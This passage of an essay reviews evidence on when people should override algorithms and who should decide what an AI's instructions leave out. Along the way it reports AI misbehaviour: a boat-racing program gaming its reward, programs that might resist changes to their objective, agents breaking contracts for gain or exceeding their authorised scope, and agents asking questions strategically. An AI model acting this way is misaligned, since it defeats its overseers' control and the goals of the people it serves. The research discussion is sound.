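On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, none of which the algorithm considered. The less accurate judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a violent offence while on release.

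The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, which would make it hard for a court to let only those judges override the algorithm. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the study is a weak test of what a person might notice by talking to a defendant.

Other evidence favours the judge. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions significantly more accurate. The score alone and a large language model alone both classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. An algorithm that is more accurate than most judges in one city may therefore be less accurate than a judge in another.

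### Hiring against the test

Firms can observe how long their hires stay, but not how long rejected applicants would have stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The median worker left after 99 days, and much of that time was paid training, so the firms particularly wanted people who would stay.

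Workers stayed about 25 per cent longer after the firms introduced the test. Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions made by 445 managers, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after allowing for differences in their applicants. Hoffman and colleagues had output figures for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that people hired as exceptions made up for leaving sooner by working faster.

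The data did not include job offers, so if a green applicant turned down a job and a yellow one took it, the manager seemed to have made an exception when she had not. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this in several ways, but they did not randomly assign managers the power to override the test. Their result also describes managers' overall records. A manager who made 5 good exceptions and 50 poor ones would look bad, and the firm might not know which 5 to keep.

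### People and AI working together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different tasks. On average, combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

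Where people did better alone than AI, combining the two beat both by an average effect size of 0.46, but where AI did better alone, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

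Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the much smaller group of results that also measured AI alone, the combinations did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

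The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models it covers are probably older than those now in use. The review does not support the idea that adding a person automatically makes a capable system more accurate.

An algorithm's advice can also change what the people supervising it do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how much a judge stands to lose from a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed it can share the blame if something goes wrong.

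People sometimes notice that an algorithm has gone wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a score predicting how likely the child is to need foster care. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They could see other information about the family, which gave them a way to spot the error. This is better evidence on overrides than most averages because it covers cases where the algorithm had failed. But the faulty scores came from bad inputs in familiar cases, not from a new kind of family.

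### Zillow's houses

The American property company Zillow began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell a few months later. It used algorithms to estimate what each house would sell for. House prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, and Zillow sold many houses for more than it expected. It bought 9,680 houses between July and September but sold only 3,032. Price growth then slowed, and in November the company announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had already reduced the recorded value of its unsold houses by $304 million. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of predicting house prices.

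Price growth had slowed many times before, so this slowdown was a distribution shift, not an event that nobody could have listed. The algorithm's forecasts were only part of the cause. Press reports and a shareholder lawsuit described Project Ketchup, an internal drive to catch up with Zillow's rivals. They alleged that managers raised offers above the prices the company's normal process had produced and limited its pricing staff's power to lower them. If so, some people made the algorithm's mistake worse, while others had noticed it but lacked the authority to correct it.

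Zillow's rival Opendoor also priced houses with algorithms but avoided a comparable loss in 2021, which suggests that Zillow's management mattered. However, Opendoor lost 928 million dollars in one quarter a year later, after mortgage rates had risen sharply. Nobody knows how much Zillow would have lost if its pricing staff had been free to change every offer. People at Zillow did decide to stop buying houses, an option the pricing algorithm did not have.

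### When to refer a case

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to guess. The same rule applies to deferral, in which an algorithm hands a case to a person. Suppose a wrong decision on a loan costs a bank 100 and referring the application to a loan officer costs 15. If the algorithm's chance of error is *e*, deciding automatically has an expected cost of 100*e*. The bank should therefore automate the decision when

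100*e* < 15, or *e* < 0.15

The referral cost of 15 has to include the officer's own mistakes. If her time costs 5, a wrong decision costs 100 and she is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a referral costs 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. But her accuracy may vary from case to case. Suppose that on a complicated application the algorithm has a 20 per cent chance of error and the officer has a 30 per cent chance. A referral then costs 35 and an automatic decision costs 20, so the bank should let the algorithm decide, although the fixed threshold of 0.15 would send the application to the officer.

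In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train a program to make predictions and, as part of the same training, to choose which cases to refer to an expert. The program learns from records of past cases, their outcomes and the expert's decisions. If it has enough suitable records, it can refer the cases on which the expert is more accurate than the program.

Both methods depend on an estimate of *e* that comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt. If the model's estimate is 0.02 when the true chance of error is 0.4, the bank automates a decision with an expected cost of 40 instead of paying 15 for a referral. A model trained on data in which defaults become rarer as income rises may give a probability of repayment close to 1 for someone with a recorded income of 400 million, where a loan officer would suspect a typing error. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019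 that a common type of neural network can make predictions with almost complete confidence for inputs far from its training data.

Checking the model's average accuracy may not reveal the problem. Suppose it estimates a 5 per cent chance of error in each of 1,000 cases and makes 50 mistakes, so its estimates are calibrated overall. If 40 of those mistakes are in 980 familiar cases and the other 10 are in 20 unfamiliar ones, the model is wrong in half the unfamiliar cases but refers none of them.

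### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Engineers can add a separate detector that flags cases unlike the training data. One obvious method is to have a program estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested this with programs trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The programs assigned a higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the photographs they were trained on.

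Some unfamiliar cases cannot be detected from the recorded data. Suppose fraudsters start applying for loans with stolen details, so that their records look just like those of honest customers. If 10 per cent of the applicants with a certain record are fraudsters, the bank should process such applications as usual, but if 90 per cent are, it should flag them. The bank's old records are the same in either case, so no program trained only on those records can choose correctly in both. A loan officer has the same problem if she sees only the record, but she can telephone the applicant to find out more.

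It can be difficult to guarantee that a program will detect unfamiliar cases, even when they never look like familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that in one such setting, a program can learn to detect them only if it can represent every possible way of classifying the inputs, except perhaps the one that flags every input as unfamiliar. Engineers normally restrict their models to far fewer ways of classifying inputs.

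Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the earlier theory as "highly pessimistic", since detectors work reasonably well in practice. Impossibility proofs often require one number of training cases to be enough for every problem of a given type. Garov and Chaudhuri let the number vary from problem to problem, and show that detection then becomes learnable in several settings where it was not under the stricter requirement. However, a designer may not know how many cases her own problem needs, and a detector that has caught past surprises may still miss later ones.

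### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics object to using these systems even on familiar cases. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and chose eight important examples, including tools for bail and child welfare. They conclude that such systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

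Many of Wang and colleagues' objections concern the gap between a good prediction and a good decision. Courts want to know about crimes but have records only of arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. The people a model is used on may differ from those in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. People may also change their behaviour to improve their score without changing what the score was meant to predict, and those who receive a bad score may have no effective way to challenge it. Wang and colleagues found that redesigning the systems would not easily remove these problems, and argue that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

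A prediction that someone will miss court also doesn't explain why. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported in 2020 that text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21 per cent among people summoned for minor offences in New York. A court that only considers whom to jail might never think of sending a reminder.

Defenders of prediction point out that judges have to predict whether defendants will return to court even without an algorithm. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of Kleinberg's co-authors, argued in 2021 that algorithms in the justice system had often failed because people built them badly, and that human decision-makers also make mistakes. If a score is banned, the court still relies on the judge's prediction, which may be less accurate and harder to inspect. A court could also use the score to decide who needs a reminder by telephone as well as by text message.

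This reply is strong for bail, where the law requires a prediction and courts record whether people return. It is weaker where an organisation has chosen to predict an outcome mainly because it has data on that outcome. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for deciding whether a particular tool is justified, including whether its data suit the task. Under this approach, each tool has to be justified separately, and the answer may differ from place to place.

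### Scoring overrides on unfamiliar cases

Most of these studies measure average performance, which rare cases hardly affect. To find out whether people do better where a model does not fit, an organisation would have to score those cases separately. Reviewers who do not know the outcomes could first mark the cases that differ from the training data. The organisation would then record both the algorithm's output and a person's decision for each case, along with the person's reason for any override.

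When the model and the person disagree, the organisation would ideally choose at random which decision to carry out. Otherwise it will again lack outcomes for rejected applicants and jailed defendants. Few courts would agree to decide someone's freedom at random, although they might allow it in cases that a judge considers finely balanced. Those cases may not include the clearest broken legs.

The test would also need a lot of data. Suppose each case has two possible answers and a person's overrides are right 60 per cent of the time. Researchers would need about 200 overrides to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing her record from coin-tossing at the usual significance level. If one decision in 1,000 leads to an override on an unfamiliar case, they would need records of about 200,000 decisions.

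Even 200 overrides of a model may be less informative than they seem if they all follow from the same surprise. If a town's only factory closes and a loan officer correctly refuses 200 loans that the model recommended, the officer has made one good judgement and applied it 200 times. Researchers would need overrides from many separate surprises to learn how well people handle new ones.

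## Who should decide what the instructions to an algorithm leave out

Someone who notices that a model has gone wrong also needs the authority to act, which Zillow's pricing staff reportedly lacked. Every instruction to an algorithm leaves out some cases that still have to be decided. The program, the person using it, a distant head office or the company that built it could decide them.

### An objective function as an incomplete contract

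*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an objective function to an employment contract. People use both to get work done the way they want, and both usually omit something that matters. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to score by circling a group of targets and never finished the race.

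Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons why contracts have gaps with reasons why objective functions do. The table illustrates the main pairs.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In an objective function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Nobody thought of a hurricane destroying the crop | Nobody thought of an obstacle in the robot's path |
| Cost | Another clause would take too much of the lawyers' time | Another case would take too much of the engineers' time |
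| Technical limits | A court cannot check how hard someone worked | No known training method can teach the behaviour |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to change the objective |
| Outside help | A judge will settle disputes | A third party will settle unclear cases |

They conclude that gaps are routine and mostly unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

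One important difference is that an employee has interests of her own before she takes the job, so her contract has to give her a reason to serve her employer's. A machine has no interests until its designers give it an objective, so in principle it has no reason to bargain with them or hold anything back. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this difference is smaller than it looks. A program whose objective differs from what its designers want may raise its score at their expense, much as an employee might put her own interests ahead of her employer's. A very capable program might even resist a change to its objective, which would give its designers a problem like renegotiating a contract.

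AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. *How to Count AIs* (2026) traces an agent's goals to its original training data, later training with examples and with rewards, the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the surroundings in which it works. A bank that buys an agent therefore gets one whose behaviour already reflects other people's choices.

### Filling gaps from law and custom

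Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. She walks round it, although nobody mentioned vases when she took the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. The worker knows that her employer, her colleagues and perhaps a court would blame her for breaking it, so she treats avoiding it as part of the agreement. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms.

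Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to fill gaps in a similar way, by predicting which actions the people around them would condemn and counting that against those actions. People may not care about the vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but the patients may care a great deal if they consider it sacred. Under this proposal, a robot would have to learn how to find out the rules of whatever community it worked in, instead of being given a fixed list of values.

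Language models can now predict that most people would disapprove of breaking a vase, but they do not necessarily act on that prediction. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested language-model agents that negotiated contracts and then carried them out. The agents left out contingencies they could have written in plain language, and broke contracts when they benefited from doing so. Telling them not to, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, made them more reliable, but often with a substantial loss of value. The test did not include arbitration or renegotiation, so it shows little about how agents would behave if an outsider could fill gaps in the contracts and punish violations.

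Courts usually fill a gap in a contract by asking what the parties intended or could reasonably expect. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) points out that these methods presuppose a human being whose intentions a court can examine. If two programs negotiated the contract, the court might have to study the instructions people gave them, and those instructions could have the same gap. Custom is also less useful in new situations than in familiar ones, such as those involving vases, because a community may have no settled view of something it has never faced.

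### What optimisation does to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm an omission can do. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the objective function includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means worsening another.

Their example is a platform whose total value is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the objective because both are hard to measure. Suppose the platform starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement, and 7 each for diversity and well-being.

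| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Program's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the program does good, because the platform has too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, the harm from each further gain outweighs the benefit. An engineer who watched only the program's score would see it improve throughout.

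Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the program settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the program could give up a little more of it for a higher score. This does not always do harm. A town could lose its whole beach and be no worse off if every pound moved from the beach to the sea wall added exactly as much value as it took away.

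Their main theorem gives the condition for real harm. The condition is that, leaving aside any lower limits on the features, the achievable states with a total value of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set for every level *u*. No extreme combination of gains and losses can then keep the total value up. Optimising any incomplete objective of the kind they study will therefore push the total below any chosen level, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition is both necessary and sufficient for this general guarantee.

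People can limit the damage by updating the objective. The platform could stop the program when revenue and engagement reach 5. If it waited until they reached 7, the value would be back at 16, but the platform could then tell the program to improve diversity and well-being instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can produce value in their model even under pessimistic assumptions about the program. In the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer notes that one version of the remedy needs a program that moves slowly enough for people to respond. The reviewers also questioned how far the results apply to current systems. Someone also has to notice that well-being is falling, which is difficult because the designers could hardly measure it and left it out for that reason.

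*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. It concludes that, under the paper's conditions, a highly capable program that finds the best strategy for almost any such objective causes a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A program that acted at random on an electricity grid would do little harm, because serious damage takes skill. Limiting a program's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

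The theorem depends on two strong assumptions: that the program knows its environment and optimises fully, and that pursuing an arbitrary goal in this way would be far worse than doing nothing. It explains how a catastrophe could happen, but its relevance depends on how closely real systems meet those conditions.

### The person on the spot

If nobody can write a complete objective, someone has to decide what to do about the things it leaves out. Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for leaving those decisions to people close to the problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in scattered pieces. He was answering economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board could run an economy by setting prices. A shipper may know which lorries are about to travel half empty, and a shopkeeper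 may know which goods a neighbour has to spare. By the time they reported this to a planning board, it might be out of date. Hayek wanted such people to make their own decisions, guided by market prices, which let them respond to a distant shortage without knowing what caused it.

Gaps in an algorithm's instructions tend to appear in particular places. An engineer who sees water coming up through a drain behind the sea wall knows about it before the council does, and long before the company that wrote the council's planning software.

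In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, Fernández-Villaverde (2020) argues that better computers do not solve Hayek's problem, because people often have no reason to reveal what they know. A factory manager who expects head office to raise his target if he reports spare capacity will probably keep quiet. Fernández-Villaverde also thinks policymakers will lack data, since reliable quarterly figures for the American economy gave only 292 observations from 1947 to 2019, and he estimated that a complex neural network needs about ten million. The objection about data has weakened, because a model trained first on other material can often learn a new task from far fewer cases, but this does not change the manager's incentive to keep quiet.

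Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts in a particular situation. A shopkeeper, for example, may have to make a customer an offer to find out what she will pay. Davidson concludes that AI can help firms plan but cannot make central planning work. But an online shop can also make offers and record the answers, so his example doesn't show a difference between people and programs.

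### When head office can copy the manager's knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can collect local knowledge and send it to the centre. They use the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore. In their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café. Each of the three can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbours like to eat. Whoever owns a café makes any decision about it that the contract doesn't cover.

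Afterwards they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each person what she would add, on average, if the three joined in a random order. The managers can't work together without headquarters. Two numbers determine the result:

- The *coordination gain*, λ, is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one.
- *Local autonomy*, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that a manager who owns her café could achieve without headquarters.

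Suppose a manager and headquarters have only her café, and an extra hour of her effort is worth 12 when they work together. The table shows what that hour adds, depending on when she joins.

| When she joins | Share of the possible orders | Headquarters owns both cafés | Managers own their cafés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | 0 | 12α |
| After headquarters but before the other manager | 1/6 | 12λ | 12 |
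| Last, after both the others | 1/3 | Same | Same |

Leaving out the last row, which doesn't depend on who owns the cafés, she receives 2λ for the hour under central ownership and 2 + 6α under local ownership. She therefore has more reason to make the effort under central ownership if

λ > 1 + 3α

If local autonomy is 0.2, the coordination gain must be above 1.6 for her to receive more under central ownership. With a gain of 1.8, she would receive 3.6 under central ownership and 3.2 under local ownership, but with a gain of 1.5, she would receive only 3 under central ownership.

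Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns both cafés. Above the threshold, all three therefore have a stronger incentive to invest under central ownership, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that they produce more in total. Below the threshold, central ownership can still be better if headquarters' efforts matter enough.

In Hayek's case, each manager's knowledge stays in her head. Headquarters can't use the second café until its manager joins, so owning both cafés doesn't help when it is dealing with only one manager. Her hour brings her 12/6 = 2 under central ownership instead of 2λ, and still 3.2 under local ownership. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the coordination gain would otherwise be. If software can extract the managers' knowledge from sales records and recorded conversations, headquarters can acquire it along with the cafés, and the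 condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI could also increase the number of cafés that headquarters can follow. If it can handle *K* out of *N* similar cafés, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and a local autonomy of 0.2, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them and about 1.2 if it can handle all ten.

### The evidence for centralisation

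Most of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from older information technology. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Firms that spend heavily on information technology have also tended to grow larger.

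The two retailers illustrate the mechanism well because their headquarters took decisions away from shop managers. The market share figures are weaker evidence, because a large chain can still let its managers choose their stock, and chains can also grow for other reasons, such as cheaper transport. An early test with a language model was less encouraging. The AI company Anthropic let one make the main decisions for a small shop, and the shop lost money after some very bad choices.

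Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because people may be better at rare cases and a machine sometimes has to react before headquarters could reply. They concede that contracts would remain incomplete even if machines made every decision, because machines increase the number of possible situations as well as helping to deal with them. Separate AI agents might therefore still need residual control rights. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

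In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters can acquire a manager's knowledge once it can be recorded. But a café's surroundings keep changing, and someone has to keep learning about them. A manager who expects headquarters to copy whatever she discovers may stop looking. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could weaken people's reasons to acquire skills, and that concentrated economic power could bring political power with it.

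### Dividing the right to decide

Several researchers would divide residual control rights between people and AI agents by type of decision. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents keep decisions that must be made very quickly, need heavy calculation, depend on information only the agent has, or are routine and carry limited risk. People would keep long-term strategy, new problems that require value judgements, and choices that could cause serious or irreversible harm. So a program could close the town's harbour gates when a wave is minutes away, but the council would decide whether to abandon the seafront.

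To apply this rule, somebody has to recognise that a problem is new, which neither people nor detectors do reliably. The risks of small decisions can also add up. If each of 1,000 routine decisions has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 63 per cent. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and also ask how an agent can refer a decision early enough for a person to understand it.

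Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider the narrower question of whether a website may stop its users from letting an AI agent operate their accounts. They propose *certified delegation*, which would protect access for agents that meet set standards for security, privacy and record-keeping. The user could withdraw an agent's authority at any time, and the website could still block agents that failed the standards.

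In an example with invented figures, a user and an agent's developer can spend 10 adapting the agent to a booking website, which would be worth 16 to them. If the website can block the agent afterwards, it can demand half of the 16. They would then lose 2, so they do not invest. If the user has an unconditional right to use the agent, they invest, but the agent causes 9 of harm by overloading the website and exposing other people's data. Certification costs 2 and reduces the harm to 1.

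| Who controls access | Do they invest? | Gain to user and developer | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The website | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The user | Yes | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| The user, if the agent is certified | Yes | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A different arrangement would be best if the figures were different. Zhang and Xu expect control by the website to work better where other people's privacy or the security of the network matters most. Their simulations illustrate the theory and do not estimate effects on any real website. A certificate also covers only the dangers its authors foresaw, although requirements such as keeping records and letting the user stop the agent can help with dangers they did not foresee.

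One reason to give some agents wider discretion is that they may be able to work out what people want from incomplete instructions. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) proposes a way to test this. A user gives an agent a partial and possibly mistaken account of a task, and the full requirements are hidden from both. An agent that follows only the stated requirements is executing the instruction literally. An agent is *outcome aligned* if it explores the situation, works out the missing requirements and meets all of them before anyone states them.

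An agent that passed such tests would need less supervision on similar tasks. But the tests measure whether it can find requirements that already exist, and the council may have no view about groundwater until it has debated it. An agent that infers too much may also exceed its authority. According to press reports, one developer shelved a model's release in 2026 because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

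An agent could instead ask when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to ask might show that an agent's objective is close to its designers', because such an agent has less to lose when a person intervenes. But they point out that a strategic agent could ask often about unimportant matters and never about the ones on which it expected people to disagree with it.

### Approving what the system proposes

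A council that keeps the final vote can still lose real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, to a program that supplies its information. Suppose a program examines 1,000 flood plans and shows the council three. The council can reject all three, but it cannot choose a plan it has never seen. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that AI systems gain real authority in this way when they choose the options and describe the trade-offs, even if managers must approve every decision.

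Park adds that some of this authority belongs to the company that built the system. An organisation can change its instructions to a language model, but it usually cannot change the training the developer used to fix the model's values. Park tested versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama on 20 business decisions with two options each, to see whether new circumstances could reverse the recommendation. Llama changed its recommendations much less readily after this training than before it, and the commercial models were about as rigid as the trained Llama or more so. In a separate task, the training also changed how Llama ranked the interests of different groups.

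Park measures how far a system's recommendations must shift before it favours a different option. His measure is relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent use to quantify distrust of a model. If a system recommends one option 90 per cent of the time in neutral circumstances, making it favour the other requires a shift of at least 0.51. If it recommends the first option 99.9 per cent of the time, the minimum is 2.76. Some rigidity is desirable, since a buyer may not want a system that anyone can steer towards an unsafe recommendation. Park recognises that the same limits prevent both harmful and legitimate changes. His results show that developers influence their customers' decisions, but he used only 20 artificial choices, so the results don't establish how often this matters in practice.

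The council could keep more real authority by checking what the program rejects. If 5 per cent of the rejected plans had been rejected wrongly, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one of these mistakes about 95 per cent of the time. The council would need an engineer who could recognise the mistake, preferably one who does not rely on the same program. It can check an ordinary program more closely than it would check an engineer, because close checking can discourage a person from investigating.

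Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the same problem. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people for loans or jobs, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. With some systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

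The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. There is therefore no record yet of how Article 14 works as a binding duty.

The article goes beyond formal authority, since a loan officer who understands a model's limits can override it more sensibly. But the studies of judges and hiring managers showed that many people make results worse when they override a model, so an organisation could follow every step in the article and still make poor decisions. The article also focuses on the person supervising the system. A loan officer can reverse a refusal, but the bank's managers still choose the objective that produced it.

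### Testing who fills gaps best

Researchers could test the proposals by having people assign real tasks to AI agents with one requirement left out of the instructions. Each person would record the full requirements beforehand in a file that neither the agent nor its supervisor could see. The researchers would randomly assign the agent to act on its own best guess, ask a person whenever it found a gap, or wait for a person to approve every step. They would compare the results with the recorded requirements, and count delays and irreversible mistakes separately.

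A separate team should also introduce events that neither the people nor the agents' designers had considered. The people assigning the tasks would have to judge these cases afterwards, without knowing whether a person or an agent had made the decision. If agents handled such events as well as people did and rarely did irreversible harm, there would be a good case for wider discretion. If they succeeded only with ordinary omissions, Miehling and colleagues' division would be safer.

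Hayek's argument needs a test over a longer period. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose studying whether firms that adopt AI move decisions towards headquarters, but that would not show whether the firms are right to do so. A chain of shops could test this by centralising decisions in randomly chosen branches and letting managers decide in the rest. If the centralised branches did better in ordinary months but worse after local surprises, the chain would know which decisions to return to managers.

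Some people would disagree about who should decide even if they agreed on how well an algorithm performs. A defendant may want a human judge to sentence him even if a program would be more consistent, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect humans to keep making some decisions because of preferences like this. Researchers can use experiments to estimate how much performance is lost by honouring such a preference, but voters and legislators have to decide whether to accept that loss.
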